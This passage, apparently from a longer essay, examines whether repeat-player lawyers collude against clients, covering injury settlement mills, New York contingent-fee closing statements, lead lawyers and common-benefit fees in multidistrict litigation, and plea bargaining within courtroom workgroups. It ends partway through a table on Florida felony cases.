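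This example doesn't depend on a friendship between the lawyer and the insurance adjuster. The lawyer saves her own time, which is one-sided self-dealing. The adjuster can get a low settlement without returning a favour, because a firm that hardly ever sues can't credibly threaten an insurer with a trial. The going rate for neck injuries may be a shared habit, much like the going rates that develop in criminal courts.

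A law firm's low settlements with an insurer would become collusion if the insurer overpaid the firm's minor claims in return for the firm keeping serious ones out of court. The firm would then be sacrificing some clients' money to get more for others. One sign would be that the insurer cut its offers on the firm's minor claims after the firm took a serious one to court. If the offers stayed the same, habit and saved time would be enough to explain the low settlements.

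Reputation is supposed to protect clients like Carla. Most injury lawyers get much of their work from other lawyers, who can judge whether a colleague prepares her cases properly and stop sending her clients if she doesn't. Engstrom argues that advertising lets settlement mills escape this check. The Supreme Court struck down bans on lawyers' advertising in 1977, and a firm that finds clients through television has little need for referrals from other lawyers. The clients themselves are poor judges of a lawyer's work, since few of them will ever have a second injury claim to compare with the first.

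The reputation that brings in referrals also differs from the one Gilson and Mnookin have in mind. A lawyer can be popular with her opponents because she is honest and efficient, or because she is easy to beat. Unlike opponents, lawyers who refer clients for a share of the fee have a reason to care which it is.

### New York's closing statements

Since 1957, most lawyers who work for contingent fees in New York City have had to file a "closing statement" at the end of each case, recording the client's recovery, the lawyer's fee and the expenses. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) studies 292,689 of these statements from Manhattan and the Bronx, filed between 2004 and 2013 and used with a judge's permission. They cover many kinds of injury claim, including medical malpractice, and are not limited to cases handled by settlement mills.

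About 84% of the cases settled, clients abandoned 13%, and only 1.3% ended in a trial or another court ruling. The outcome of the rest is unknown. Nearly half of the cases ended before anyone filed a lawsuit.

Trials used to be more common, at least for claims from car accidents. H. Laurence Ross's *Settled Out of Court* (1970) is a classic study of how insurers handled these claims, using data from 1962. Helland and colleagues calculate from Ross's figures that 73% of claimants with a lawyer settled and 15% went to trial. Of the cases in which a claimant filed suit, 51% settled and 25% went to trial, compared with 91% and 2.4% in New York. The two sets of cases differ in many ways, but lawyers who never go to trial are much more common now than in Ross's time.

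That doesn't necessarily mean lawyers are failing their clients. Half of the New York settlements were for $12,000 or less, which gives the lawyer about $4,000 at most. In a random sample of 100 cases, experts' fees averaged $3,654 where a lawyer hired experts, and the lawyer absorbs such expenses if the client loses. For claims of this size, a full trial would be a waste of money even if the lawyer cared only about the client.

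The average recovery was $89,168 in settled cases and $92,534 in cases decided in court. At first sight, this is reassuring, because clients who settled got almost as much on average without the risk. Only 29% of plaintiffs won anything in court, though the winners received $315,187 on average. If a typical case were worth these amounts, going to court would gain the client an average of a little over $2,000 after the lawyer's one-third fee and before any extra expenses, but with a 71% chance of getting nothing. The lawyer would gain about $1,100 for the additional work, so it would make sense for both to settle.

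The cases that went to court may have differed from the ones that settled, so the two published averages don't show whether clients lost money by settling. That depends on what the settled cases would have brought in court, which nobody knows. If those cases were stronger and would have averaged $120,000 in court, the clients gave up about $31,000 each on average by settling. With the same published averages, the clients would have gained about $29,000 each on average if their cases were weaker and would have brought only $60,000.

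Settled cases may be stronger than those that go to trial. If defendants usually know more than plaintiffs about what went wrong, they should settle the claims they expect to lose and fight the rest. Helland and colleagues cite a study by Studdert and Mello, who had experts score the insurance files in medical malpractice cases and found that strong claims were more likely to settle. If the same is true of injury claims in New York, the equal averages suggest that clients accept less than their cases would bring in court. Some of that reduction would be reasonable in exchange for avoiding delay and risk.

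But a simple theory in which defendants know more also predicts that settlements will be larger on average than awards in court, and in New York they were not. Helland and colleagues suggest that the cases that settle may differ little from those that don't, or may differ in both directions so that the differences cancel out. In a companion paper, they show that the figures fit both a model with no selection and generalised versions of the standard models, which do involve selection.

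The average for cases decided in court is also sensitive to a few very large awards. The top 1% of these cases, about 38, brought in at least $2 million each and together account for more than a fifth of all the money awarded. A handful of different verdicts could therefore have moved the average by thousands of dollars.

Even a perfect comparison of averages could miss the harm that Engstrom describes. In the neck-injury example, nine clients out of ten gained from the going rate and the tenth lost $50,000, so someone who looked at the typical client would conclude that the firm did good work. To find such losses, a researcher would have to sort the New York cases by how badly the client was hurt and how many cases the firm handled.

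In the sample of 100 cases, the lawyer nearly always took a third of the recovery after expenses, the legal maximum for most cases. In 1955, before New York introduced the limit, an official report found that 60% of the fee agreements lawyers had filed gave them half the recovery. Lawyers apparently don't compete much on price, and that costs clients money whether or not their lawyers go easy on insurers. A client who recovers $12,000 pays about $4,000 for a case that may have taken a few hours.

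People who need money quickly may have good reasons to settle early. Claims in New York came disproportionately from poor neighbourhoods such as Harlem and the Bronx, where a few thousand dollars now may be worth more than a larger sum in three years. Waiting can also be expensive. In one case, a company that had lent the client money during the suit took more than $79,000 of the $975,000 settlement. A lawyer who recommends a quick $20,000 to someone who can't pay the rent may be giving good advice, but she should explain what the client is giving up. No judge will normally check that she did, although judges review class action settlements.

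Engstrom proposes requiring all contingent-fee lawyers to publish closing statements, so that clients can see how much a firm usually recovers and how long it takes. In New York the statements remain confidential, so Carla could not have looked up her lawyer's record. Even if she could have, she, like the researchers, would have had trouble telling whether a firm with high average recoveries had excellent lawyers or accepted only the clients with the worst injuries.

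## Lead lawyers in mass suits and class settlements

When thousands of people sue over the same drug or implant, a judge chooses a few lawyers to negotiate for all of them. The same plaintiffs' lawyers get these posts repeatedly, and they often face the same defence firms. The clients didn't hire these negotiators, so they have even less influence over them than Carla had over hers. But judges have some power over the lawyers' pay, and a few of the settlements are public, so outsiders can see their terms.

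### How a few lawyers come to speak for thousands

Suppose a faulty hip implant has injured Dora and 5,000 other people. American courts can handle their claims together in two ways. In a class action, one or two people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If the judge approves a settlement, it binds everyone in the class who hasn't opted out, including people who never heard of the suit. In multidistrict litigation (MDL), Dora files her own suit and keeps her own lawyer, but a panel of federal judges sends all the suits to one judge, who handles everything before trial. The unresolved cases are then supposed to return to their home courts, but only 2.9% had done so by the end of 2013, according to *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* (Burch and Williams, 2017).

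Multidistrict litigation has grown as Congress and the courts have made nationwide class actions harder to bring. Burch (2017) reports in *Monopolies in Multidistrict Litigation* that its share of the federal civil caseload rose from 16% in 2002 to 39% in 2015.

A judge in a mass suit can't consult hundreds of lawyers about every decision, so she appoints a committee of them to run the plaintiffs' side. Judges often accept a list of names the lawyers have agreed on, though some invite applications instead. They mostly look for experience, enough money to finance the suit and the ability to get on with colleagues. The judge in a suit over Biomet hip implants emailed the applicants' names to other judges and asked whom to avoid. A judge who handled litigation after Hurricane Katrina wrote that he mainly looked for team players. A lawyer who wants to be appointed again therefore has a reason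 not to make trouble in the current suit.

Lead lawyers earn a "common-benefit fee" on top of what their own clients pay them. In an example from Bradt and Rave, a client agrees to pay her own lawyer 40% of whatever she recovers. The judge sets aside 6% of the recovery for the lead lawyers and her lawyer keeps 34%, so she still pays 40% in total. Lead lawyers collect this fee from thousands of people at once, and Burch found common-benefit fees ranging from $4 million to more than $356 million.

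Dora has probably never spoken to the lead lawyers and can't know what the defendant would have paid. Her own lawyer can judge that better, but he has reasons to keep quiet. Lead lawyers hand out paid work and often help the judge divide the common-benefit fee, and he may hope to join them in the next suit. He usually can't threaten the defendant with a trial either, because the MDL judge tries only a handful of test cases. Lawyers within the leading group spoke freely to Burch and Williams only anonymously, since they could lose money in other suits if they openly disagreed with the group.

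### Who gets the posts

Burch and Williams looked at every MDL over a defective product or dishonest sales practice that was pending on 14 May 2013, apart from one whose records were not available online. The 73 proceedings contained about 312,500 lawsuits. Lawyers who held more than one post in the data filled 62.8% of the 1,221 leadership posts on the plaintiffs' side, and 50 lawyers filled 30%. One judge inflated these figures by giving the same 62 lawyers posts in four related proceedings over pelvic mesh implants. If those four count as one, the repeat players' share drops to 54.9%.

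Individual defence lawyers seldom appeared more than once, but their firms did. Lawyers from repeat-player firms held 82.3% of the 414 defence posts. Defendants hire these firms directly and may work with a different partner each time, so any goodwill between the two sides would often have to depend on the firm rather than on individual lawyers.

Burch and Williams then drew a network that linked each lead lawyer, for either side, to the proceedings in which he or she held a post. They used three measures of a lawyer's importance:

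- **Degree** counts direct links, so it rises with every proceeding a lawyer helps to lead.
- **Betweenness** measures how often a lawyer lies on the shortest path between two others. One lawyer alone connected the asbestos and Deepwater Horizon oil spill proceedings to the rest of the network.
- **Eigenvector centrality** gives more weight to links with well-connected people and proceedings.

The three measures identified much the same group of plaintiffs' lawyers, and two lawyers were in the top five on all three. But the network only records shared appointments, so two lawyers who sat on six committees together may be close friends or may have repeatedly fought over fees. Burch and Williams describe this part of their work as a way to generate hypotheses, not test them.

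### What the two sides agreed

By May 2016, 31 of the 73 proceedings had ended in mass settlements outside the class-action rules. Most of these agreements were confidential, and Burch and Williams could obtain only 13, from ten proceedings. Those ten contained 64,107 federal lawsuits, or more than 65,000 according to later slides (Burch 2020). Neither figure is a count of the people the settlements covered. Both leave out state lawsuits that ended under the same deals. In one proceeding, the two settlements dealt with 6,012 claims, but there were only 474 federal lawsuits. The totals also include lawsuits that the 13 agreements may not have covered. Nearly a third were against American Medical Systems, a maker of pelvic mesh, and the only public agreement in that proceeding covered the clients of just two law firms.

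At least one of the five plaintiffs' lawyers with the highest degree in the network helped to lead each of the ten proceedings. The number of posts they held partly explains this. Each of the five held posts in 11 to 18 of the 73 proceedings, so random assignment would still have placed at least one of them in about two-thirds of all proceedings.

The table lists the main terms, with counts from Burch and Williams's article and Burch's slides. The two sources differ only on the number of settlements that returned money to the defendant, with three counted in the slides and four described in the article.

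| Term | Settlements, out of 13 | Who benefits most directly |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant can cancel if too few plaintiffs accept | 13 | Defendant |
| Lawyers must recommend the deal to all their clients, or do their best to sign them up | 11 | Defendant |
| Some part of the deal pays the lead lawyers or raises their fee | 11 | Lead lawyers |
| Lawyers must register every claim they hold, including those not yet filed | 9 | Defendant |
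| Lawyers must drop clients who refuse, or risk having other clients expelled from the deal | 7 | Defendant |
| Some unspent money goes back to the defendant | 3 or 4 | Defendant |
| People who had no lawyer by a set date get less | 3 | Defendant |

The settlement over the painkiller Vioxx required at least 85% acceptance, and those over DePuy hip implants required at least 94%. In the settlement over Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, a single refusal allowed the manufacturer to cancel the deal or pay less.

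The duty to recommend the deal can give Dora's lawyer a reason to act against her interests. Suppose he has 100 clients, charges a 40% fee, and is offered a settlement that would pay them $10 million in total. After the lead lawyers took their 6%, he would keep 34%, or $3.4 million. Dora would get $200,000 from the settlement, but her injury is so severe that she could expect $500,000 at trial. In the strictest version of this term, he can't enrol any of the other 99 clients unless he recommends the deal to Dora too, and he must stop representing her if she refuses. His share of her extra $300,000 would be $120,000 at most, so he has little reason to pursue it.

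Some plaintiffs' lawyers objected that this term in the Vioxx settlement broke their ethical rules. The parties then reinterpreted it to mean that a lawyer should recommend the deal only to clients who would be better off accepting. Several later settlements required only "best efforts" to reach the specified numbers.

The fee terms matter most for collusion because the defendant can use them to give the lead lawyers something those lawyers value more than a larger settlement. In this invented example, the defendant would save $20 million by agreeing to a higher common-benefit rate.

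| | Fee of 6% | Fee of 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Total settlement | $500 million | $480 million |
| Lead lawyers | $30 million | $43.2 million |
| Clients' own lawyers | $170 million | $148.8 million |
| Clients | $300 million | $288 million |

The lead lawyers gain $13.2 million from a deal that costs the clients $12 million. Ann's negotiator had to wait for Bill's negotiator to reward her with a favour in some later sale, and she couldn't be sure of getting it. Lead lawyers can get their reward in the same contract, so they and the defendant could strike this bargain even if they never expected to meet again.

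A higher rate for the lead lawyers does not by itself cost clients anything if it comes out of their own lawyers' share. In the example, the clients lose only because the total is smaller. Their own lawyers lose even more, so they have reason to object to the fee. Many did in the Vioxx litigation, where the settlement raised the lead lawyers' rate from 3% to 8%. After the objections, the judge set the rate at 6.5%, or about $315 million. But nobody opposed an increase from 3% to 5% in the DePuy litigation, or one from 4% to 9% in the litigation over the contraceptives Yasmin and Yaz. Even lawyers who object to the rate may not notice, or be able to prove, that the defendant would have paid a larger total.

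### Six thousand claims over Propulsid

The oldest of the 13 settlements concerned Propulsid, a Johnson & Johnson company's heartburn drug that some patients blamed for deaths and heart problems. Plaintiffs who joined gave up the right to sue before three doctors decided whether they qualified for any money. A second settlement, on similar terms, later covered people the first had left out.

| | First settlement (2004) | Second settlement (2005) |
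|---|---|---|
| Death claims that had to join | 85% | 90% |
| Injury claims that had to join | 75% | 95% |
| Claims reviewed | 4,245 | 1,767 |
| Claims that qualified | 32 | 5 |
| Paid to claimants | $3.67 million | $2.85 million |
| Fees and costs negotiated by the lead lawyers | $22.5 million | $4.1 million |

The lead lawyers also received about $400,000 that the judge had set aside from earlier individual settlements, bringing their total to $27 million. The claimants received about $6.5 million, so the lead lawyers got more than $4 for every $1 paid to the people they represented. If they had earned 6% of what claimants were paid, they would have received about $390,000. More than $8 million went to a Canadian compensation programme for the drug and a similar sum to a public health charity in Louisiana. Burch calculates that at least $45 million went back to Johnson & Johnson.

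The 5,975 people who got nothing may have had weak claims. Linking a death to a particular drug can be difficult, and a good lawyer can't win much for a client whose illness had another cause. But Johnson & Johnson had put $87 million into the first settlement, so it was evidently prepared to pay far more than the claimants received. The company also had no obvious reason to care whether $22.5 million went to the lead lawyers or to their clients. If the lead lawyers accepted strict medical criteria because their own fee was secure, this was collusion in the sense used here. The public figures fit that explanation, but they also fit one in which the doctors applied reasonable criteria to thousands of weak claims.

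Propulsid is also an extreme case. Burch and Williams quote a *New York Times* report that lawyers would receive $800 million, about a third of the first DePuy settlement. That would leave some $1.6 billion for the patients.

### Would newcomers have done better?

The lead lawyers in the Propulsid case told the court that their settlement promised to become a template, and every later settlement in the data used some of its terms. The settlements often had drafters in common, and one company administered four of them, including DePuy and Yasmin/Yaz.

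Burch and Williams find it worrying that the same people keep producing similar deals that benefit themselves. But lawyers routinely copy contracts, because a judge is less likely to object to a clause that another judge has already accepted. The repeated wording could therefore come from a shared habit. A newcomer would probably have started from the Propulsid agreement too, since it was on the public record.

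To tell whether repeat players cause these terms, a researcher would need comparable settlements negotiated by newcomers. There are hardly any, and Burch and Williams say they can't show whether repeat play leaves clients better or worse off. The ten proceedings show no simple pattern. In the litigation over the contraceptive NuvaRing, repeat players held only 35% of the leadership posts, but the lead lawyers' fees and costs reached 15.5%, the highest rate of all. In the Zimmer Durom hip implant litigation, repeat players held all three posts and the rate was 4%. Burch and Williams think a few very well-connected lawyers matter more than the overall share, but ten proceedings are too few to test that.

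They also didn't compare settlements between regular opponents with settlements between strangers, so their results provide little evidence about whether opposing lawyers do each other favours. The appointments they studied date from 2013 or earlier, so the data can't show whether the same people still dominate.

### The argument for experienced lead lawyers

Bradt and Rave object to Burch's comparison of lead lawyers to a cartel. Competition normally helps buyers, and Dora buys legal services. But she is also selling her promise to drop her claim, and only one company wants to buy it. If 5,000 people bargain with that company separately, it can play them off against each other. They are in the position of workers in a town with one employer, and Bradt and Rave think they need something like a union.

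Plaintiffs who settle together can also offer the company an end to the whole dispute. That can be worth more to the company than the sum of the individual claims, because if it settles piecemeal, it may pay off the weak claims and still face the strong ones in court, while uncertainty hurts its share price. Terms that push plaintiffs to accept can therefore help them get a larger total payment.

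Suppose 1,000 plaintiffs could settle separately for $100,000 each, or $100 million in all, and the company would pay up to $120 million to be rid of every claim. Leave aside the fees that clients pay their own lawyers. The lead lawyers could then reach any of these deals:

| | Company pays | Lead lawyers get | Each plaintiff gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs receive most of the premium | $120 million | $5 million | $115,000 |
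| Lead lawyers take the whole premium | $120 million | $20 million | $100,000 |
| Lead lawyers sell the claims cheaply | $110 million | $20 million | $90,000 |

All three could contain the same clauses about cancellation, recommendations and fees. Bradt and Rave are right that such clauses don't show that the plaintiffs lost, but nor do they show that the plaintiffs received the premium, and Burch thinks the plaintiffs probably didn't. Resolving the disagreement would require knowing what the claims were worth without the settlement, which nobody has been able to measure.

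Experienced lawyers also bring more obvious advantages. A suit over a drug may require years of scientific work before anyone is paid, and a lawyer who has never run one may not have the money or know which experts to hire. She may also not know how much plaintiffs with similar injuries received in earlier suits, whereas the defendant will. Burch and Williams accept that experience has these advantages. The defendant would have its repeat players no matter who led the plaintiffs.

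Bradt and Rave also doubt that the leading lawyers are as united as the critics suggest. In the Zimmer Durom litigation, the firm with the most clients objected to a settlement that two other prominent repeat players had negotiated. Unlike class members, plaintiffs in an MDL must agree to a settlement before it binds them. This protects them, though less so if their lawyers will drop them for refusing.

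Bradt and Rave accept that this bargaining power has a downside. Like Galanter's repeat players, lead lawyers in an MDL have some freedom to trade one case against another, for instance by accepting less for the worst injuries to get a deal for everyone. Bradt and Rave think this makes the lawyers more effective for plaintiffs as a group but more dangerous to any one plaintiff.

### How courts look for collusion

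Class actions offer the most protection against a bad deal. The judge must find the settlement fair, reasonable and adequate, and also decides the lawyers' fee. Class members can object and appeal. In a settlement over Sulzer hip implants, the company pledged almost all its assets to people who accepted, so anyone who refused would have to wait at least six years to be paid. Objectors appealed, and the two sides removed the pledge and improved the payments before the appeals court ruled.

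Both sides usually defend the settlement by the time it reaches the judge, so she hears little about its weaknesses unless somebody objects. Courts therefore look for warning signs in the terms. In *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states listed three:

1. The lawyers receive a disproportionate share of the settlement, or a large fee when the class gets no money.
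2. The defendant promises not to contest the lawyers' fee up to an agreed amount, which lawyers call a "clear sailing" clause.
3. If the judge awards a smaller fee, the defendant keeps the difference and the class does not.

The buyers in that case complained that headset makers had not warned them about hearing loss. The settlement gave $100,000 to charity, nothing to the buyers for their losses, and up to $800,000 in fees to their lawyers. The third sign makes such a fee hard to correct. If the judge had cut the fee to $200,000, the companies would have saved $600,000 and the buyers would still have received nothing, so an objector would have had little to gain. The appeals court sent the case back for a closer look, without deciding that the settlement was unfair.

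These signs show how the two sides divided the money, but not whether the total was too low. If the lawyers take a modest 20% of a $50 million settlement and leave out the suspicious clauses, the settlement will pass all three tests even if the defendant would have paid $100 million.

A defendant can also settle for less by choosing which lawyer to settle with. Suppose three lawyers have each filed a class action for the same million customers, whose claims are worth $100 million. The best-prepared lawyer would insist on $80 million. The defendant offers $20 million, plus a $5 million fee, to the one who has done the least work. If she refuses, it can make the same offer to one of her rivals, whose settlement would end her case and leave her without a fee. This is called a reverse auction because the lawyers compete to settle their clients' claims for less.

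The federal appeals court in Chicago dealt with this danger in *Reynolds v. Beneficial National Bank* (2002), a case about loans that customers took out against their expected tax refunds. The court found no proof of a reverse auction, but thought the circumstances were suspicious enough that the trial judge should have examined the settlement more closely, in particular by trying to estimate what the claims would be worth if the case continued. That estimate addresses the problem that the three Bluetooth signs do not reveal, although it may be little better than a guess when few similar cases have gone to trial.

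A reverse auction doesn't require the participants to have a long relationship or remember past dealings. A newcomer may even be the defendant's ideal partner, because she can't afford a trial and has no reputation to lose. If judges passed over experienced lawyers to stop them from trading favours, they could make reverse auctions easier. An MDL judge makes them harder by appointing one group to negotiate for everyone, and so does the rule that each plaintiff must personally accept the deal.

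No rule requires a judge to approve a private settlement in an MDL, but judges approved the deal to some degree in 53% of the 34 proceedings in Burch's data that had ended this way by 2020. Some of these judges had held no test trials and had not yet ruled on the main legal and scientific questions, so they had little basis for estimating what the claims were worth. In about two-thirds of the proceedings, judges also helped to close the deal by ordering plaintiffs who refused to settle to produce evidence for their claims, sometimes at very short notice. Such an order can weed out baseless claims, but it can also frighten someone with a good claim and no lawyer into accepting the settlement.

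Rule 16.1, in force since 1 December 2025, is the first of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure written specifically for MDL. It encourages judges to hold an early planning meeting and to ask the parties how to choose lead lawyers, whether to review the appointments periodically, what part those lawyers should play in settlement and how to pay them. A judge could use that periodic review to replace a lead lawyer who had neglected some of the plaintiffs. But the rule leaves most of this to her discretion, and it does not require her to review a private settlement. Nor does following it let her detect whether one lawyer has quietly promised to support another for a post in the next suit.

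Burch proposes that judges tie common-benefit fees to what the plaintiffs actually gain. The timing of the fee would matter as much as the percentage. In June 2005, the judge in the Propulsid litigation approved the $22.5 million fee, without objection, based on the money Johnson & Johnson had deposited for claimants. By early 2008, the doctors had found only 11 of the first 1,356 claimants eligible for a payment.

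## Prosecutors, defenders and judges who share a courtroom

A county has one chief prosecutor and a limited number of judges. Many counties also have a public defender's office, which employs lawyers to represent people who can't afford their own. The same prosecutors, defenders and judges therefore meet in court day after day, with a different defendant each time. The defendant may lose years of his freedom, and he often has no say in who bargains for him.

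Most convictions come from a plea bargain, in which the defendant gives up the right to a trial and pleads guilty in return for some leniency. *A Study of Plea Bargaining, Political Power, and Case Outcomes* (Grodensky, 2023) puts the share of prosecuted cases that end this way at around 95%. The share is lower among all cases in which prosecutors file charges. *Exploring Plea Negotiation Processes and Outcomes in Milwaukee and St. Louis County* (Stemen, Huebner and colleagues) reports that guilty pleas resolved 82% of charged cases in St. Louis County, Missouri, and 65% in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin. Courts or prosecutors dismissed another 12% in St. Louis County and 25% in Milwaukee County. If dismissed cases are excluded, the plea shares rise to about 93% and 87%. Dismissals matter in judging a defence lawyer because a client whose case is dismissed has done better than one who gets a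 generous bargain.

In both counties, bargaining usually follows four steps:

1. The prosecutor reads the police report and decides whether to go ahead.
2. The prosecutor offers a set of charges and a recommended sentence.
3. The two lawyers discuss weaknesses in the evidence and reasons for leniency.
4. The judge reviews the plea and passes sentence.

Lawyers in St. Louis County normally agree on the sentence too, and judges don't change these agreements. Lawyers in Milwaukee County rarely agree on it, so a defendant there pleads guilty without knowing exactly what sentence the judge will impose.

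### The workgroup and its going rates

In *Felony Justice* (1977), the political scientists James Eisenstein and Herbert Jacob described the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer as a workgroup whose members depend on one another. The prosecutor needs the defence lawyer to persuade clients to accept reasonable plea offers, and the defence lawyer needs the prosecutor to make such offers and share evidence early. The judge needs them both to settle nearly every case because, as a Florida judge told Metcalfe in *The Role of Courtroom Workgroups in Felony Case Dispositions* (2016), "the system can't handle everything being tried".

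The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, says members of the workgroup all want to reduce uncertainty, finish cases quickly, get along with each other and do justice. Reducing uncertainty matters most, because a trial takes a lot of time and nobody can predict what the jury will do.

Going rates help with all four. In a criminal court, the going rate is the customary sentence for a type of case. It depends on the offence, the defendant's record and the strength of the evidence, and it varies by courthouse. *Insider Justice* (Nardulli, 1986) found that almost 80% of sentences in the nine counties it studied fell into one of a few well-defined clusters.

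Sudnow (1965), in *Normal crimes*, had already described something similar in a public defender's office. The lawyers there shared a picture of how crimes such as burglary are usually committed and what sort of people commit them. If a new case fitted the picture, the defender and the prosecutor already knew which lesser charge to settle on. A burglary, for example, would typically become petty theft. This saves time, but a defender who starts by checking whether the case is normal may never ask whether her client committed the crime.

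### A burglary, from charge to plea

Suppose the police arrest Evan, who has one earlier conviction, for taking tools from a neighbour's garage. The prosecutor charges him with burglary and theft. According to the National Institute of Justice, prosecutors generally start with the most serious charges the evidence will support, which gives them something to bargain away. Evan's public defender has 84 other open cases. (A defender in Metcalfe's study once had about 85 at the same time.) The local going rate for such a burglary is eight months in jail. The prosecutor offers to drop the theft charge and recommend that sentence if Evan pleads guilty to burglary.

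If Evan refuses and a jury convicts him, he will probably get a longer sentence. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers estimates that defendants who go to trial receive sentences three times as long, on average, as they would have received for pleading guilty. A simple comparison of sentences would exaggerate this "trial penalty", because people who go to trial tend to face more serious charges. In Metcalfe's Florida cases, the main charge was a violent crime for 54% of the defendants who went to trial and 20% of those who pleaded guilty. But suppose the factor of three is right for Evan, so he would get 24 months.

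With a 60% chance of conviction, his average sentence from a trial would be 0.6 × 24, or 14.4 months. Eight months is better unless the chance of conviction is below a third.

Jail before trial makes pleading guilty more attractive. If Evan can't pay bail and would wait six months for his trial, he will serve those six months even if the jury acquits him. The time would count towards his sentence if he pleaded guilty, so an acquittal would mean only two months less in jail than the plea would. A trial makes sense only if his chance of conviction is below about 11%, so he could sensibly plead guilty even if he were innocent. Some defendants told Stemen and colleagues that they had pleaded guilty because they were in jail or because the case dragged on.

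| | Gains from the plea | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | A certain conviction and time for other cases | The chance of a longer sentence |
| Judge | A free courtroom and little risk of an appeal | Control over the sentence, where judges follow the lawyers' agreement |
| Public defender | Time for 84 other clients | The chance to win the case |
| Evan | Protection from a 24-month sentence | The chance of an acquittal and a public test of the evidence |

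The dropped theft charge probably gains Evan nothing. Nardulli reports that reducing the main charge normally shortens a sentence, but dropping an extra charge does not.

Now suppose that the police searched Evan's van without a warrant. His defender could ask the judge to exclude the tools from evidence, which would take her ten hours. She has a 40% chance of success, and without the tools the prosecutor would have to drop the case. If the eight-month offer stays open meanwhile, the request would save Evan 3.2 months on average. She doesn't make it, and there are several possible reasons:

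- She would rather have the ten hours to herself. This is one-sided self-dealing.
- Another client needs the ten hours more. She works a full week either way, so the shortage is the fault of whoever sets the office's budget.
- She expects the prosecutor to do something for her in return. This is collusion between delegates, and Evan pays for it.
- Nobody in this courthouse challenges searches in garage burglaries. This is a shared habit.
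- The prosecutor withdraws his offer from anyone who challenges a search. If the challenge fails and Evan then has a 90% chance of conviction, filing it would cost him about 13 months on average, so she is right to advise against it.

In every case, the court's records would show a guilty plea at the going rate. Money gives her no reason to choose one way or the other. American ethics rules forbid lawyers to charge fees that depend on the result of a criminal case, so a defence lawyer's marginal stake is zero. (The client isn't trying to win money in any case, but a lawyer could otherwise charge by the month saved.)

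### Whom the defence lawyer serves

The sociologist Abraham Blumberg argued in 1967 that defence lawyers serve the court at their clients' expense. In a passage that Metcalfe quotes, he wrote that people in the criminal courts give up their professional commitments for the "higher claims of the court organization". Blumberg also described how court staff help a private lawyer look influential, which he has to do if he wants a large fee. In return, the lawyer persuades the client to accept the deal. Helping him takes the staff almost no effort and benefits him directly, so it could give him a reason to go easy on people he will meet again.

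The legal scholar Albert Alschuler made a similar charge in 1975, with more attention to money. As Nardulli summarises him, a private lawyer can get rich by becoming known for winning trials, or by taking many clients for modest fees and pleading them all guilty. A Houston lawyer told Alschuler that someone who cared only about money would ideally do both, with one famous trial a year and guilty pleas in every other case. Alschuler thought public defenders had no financial pressure to sacrifice one client for another, but that their caseloads and constant contact with prosecutors caused other problems. He quoted a comparison of the two sides to wrestlers who fight each other every night in a different city and mainly want to make sure that neither gets badly hurt.

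Others have suspected insiders of doing too much for their clients. In 1930, Raymond Moley described lawyers who hung up their hats and coats in Chicago's courtrooms each morning as if they worked there, got clients through the clerks and bailiffs, and seemed to win unusually often. Half a century later, in Operation Greylord, federal agents staged fake crimes and carried hidden recorders in the same county's courts. The investigation led to the conviction of several judges, lawyers and police officers. When a lawyer bribes a judge or does a prosecutor a favour to get a client off, the defendant benefits at the public's expense.

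A third view is that regular lawyers create the going rates and then apply them to everyone. Insiders' clients should do worse than other defendants if Blumberg is right, better if Moley is right, and about the same if going rates decide most cases.

### Insiders and outsiders in nine counties

Nardulli compared these predictions with the records of almost 7,500 felony defendants in nine medium-sized counties in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania, mostly from 1979 and 1980. He counted public defenders as regulars, along with any private lawyer who handled about 1% of a county's sampled cases or whom judges and prosecutors named as one. The judges and prosecutors also rated the regulars on trial skill and on how accommodating, trustworthy and predictable they were. Nardulli could therefore classify regulars as "nice", "good", both or neither.

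He looked at whether the prosecutor reduced the charges, whether first offenders went to jail, and how repeat offenders' sentences compared with the going rate. He controlled for differences between cases, such as the seriousness of the offence and whether the defendant was in jail before trial. Of 220 estimates of the effect of the type of lawyer, 16 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 11. The 16 didn't form a pattern either. For example, repeat offenders represented by regulars got lighter sentences in St. Clair County, but first offenders represented by regulars in Kalamazoo were more likely to go to jail.

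But in Peoria, Saginaw and Erie, regulars' clients were about 15 percentage points less likely to have their cases dismissed, whether the regular was a public defender or a private lawyer. This is a big difference, since only 4–18% of trial-court cases in the nine counties ended in dismissal.

Nardulli suggests that outsiders raise points that insiders consider irrelevant, and that a prosecutor with a doubtful case may drop it to avoid the trouble. He sees this as consistent with the third view, since the insiders are only following local norms. But if raising such points gets doubtful cases dismissed, a client whose lawyer doesn't raise them ends up with a conviction that an outsider might have prevented, even if the lawyer isn't doing anyone a favour.

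The people who hired outsiders may also have had better cases. Nardulli could control for the charge and the defendant's record but not for the strength of the evidence, and his figures explained very little of why some cases were dismissed and others weren't. Earlier research doesn't settle the question. A survey of Cleveland's courts in the 1920s found fewer convictions among clients of politically connected lawyers. Nardulli's earlier work in Chicago found that outsiders got more dismissals in the drug courts and better sentences in the main felony courts. A later study by Phillips and Ekland-Olsen found no difference.

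Most of the nine counties also left little room for favours over sentences, because either the prosecutor's office controlled its assistants' offers or the judges refused to be bound by agreements on the sentence. Montgomery County gave individual prosecutors the most freedom, but lawyers there could steer a guilty plea to a judge they liked, and that kind of favour might not show up in Nardulli's measures. He also warns that the results may not apply to big cities.

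Comparing insiders with outsiders can't show whether the going rate is too harsh. Suppose regular lawyers' reluctance to challenge searches has kept the rate for burglary at eight months, when harder bargaining would have brought it down to six. An outsider's client would also get eight months, so Nardulli would have found no difference between the lawyers, even though the regulars' reluctance had added two months to every burglary sentence.

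### Familiar faces in a Florida courthouse

Nardulli knew how often a lawyer appeared in court, but did not test whether particular lawyers and prosecutors had dealt with each other before. Metcalfe tested this using 905 felony cases begun between 2002 and 2010, drawn from the files of a public defender's office in one of Florida's larger counties. Because trials were so rare, she included all 408 she could find and added 497 randomly chosen guilty pleas. The cases involved 66 prosecutors, 118 defence lawyers and 36 judges.

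She expected people who knew each other to settle more often. The table compares cases involving people who had appeared together earlier in her sample with cases involving people who had not. The last column converts her estimates into the share of cases that would go to trial, starting from 1.25%, roughly the trial rate in the office's files.

| Who had appeared together before | Odds of a guilty plea | Share going to trial, if 1.25% do so otherwise |
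|---|---|---|
| Judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer | 36% lower | 1.9% |
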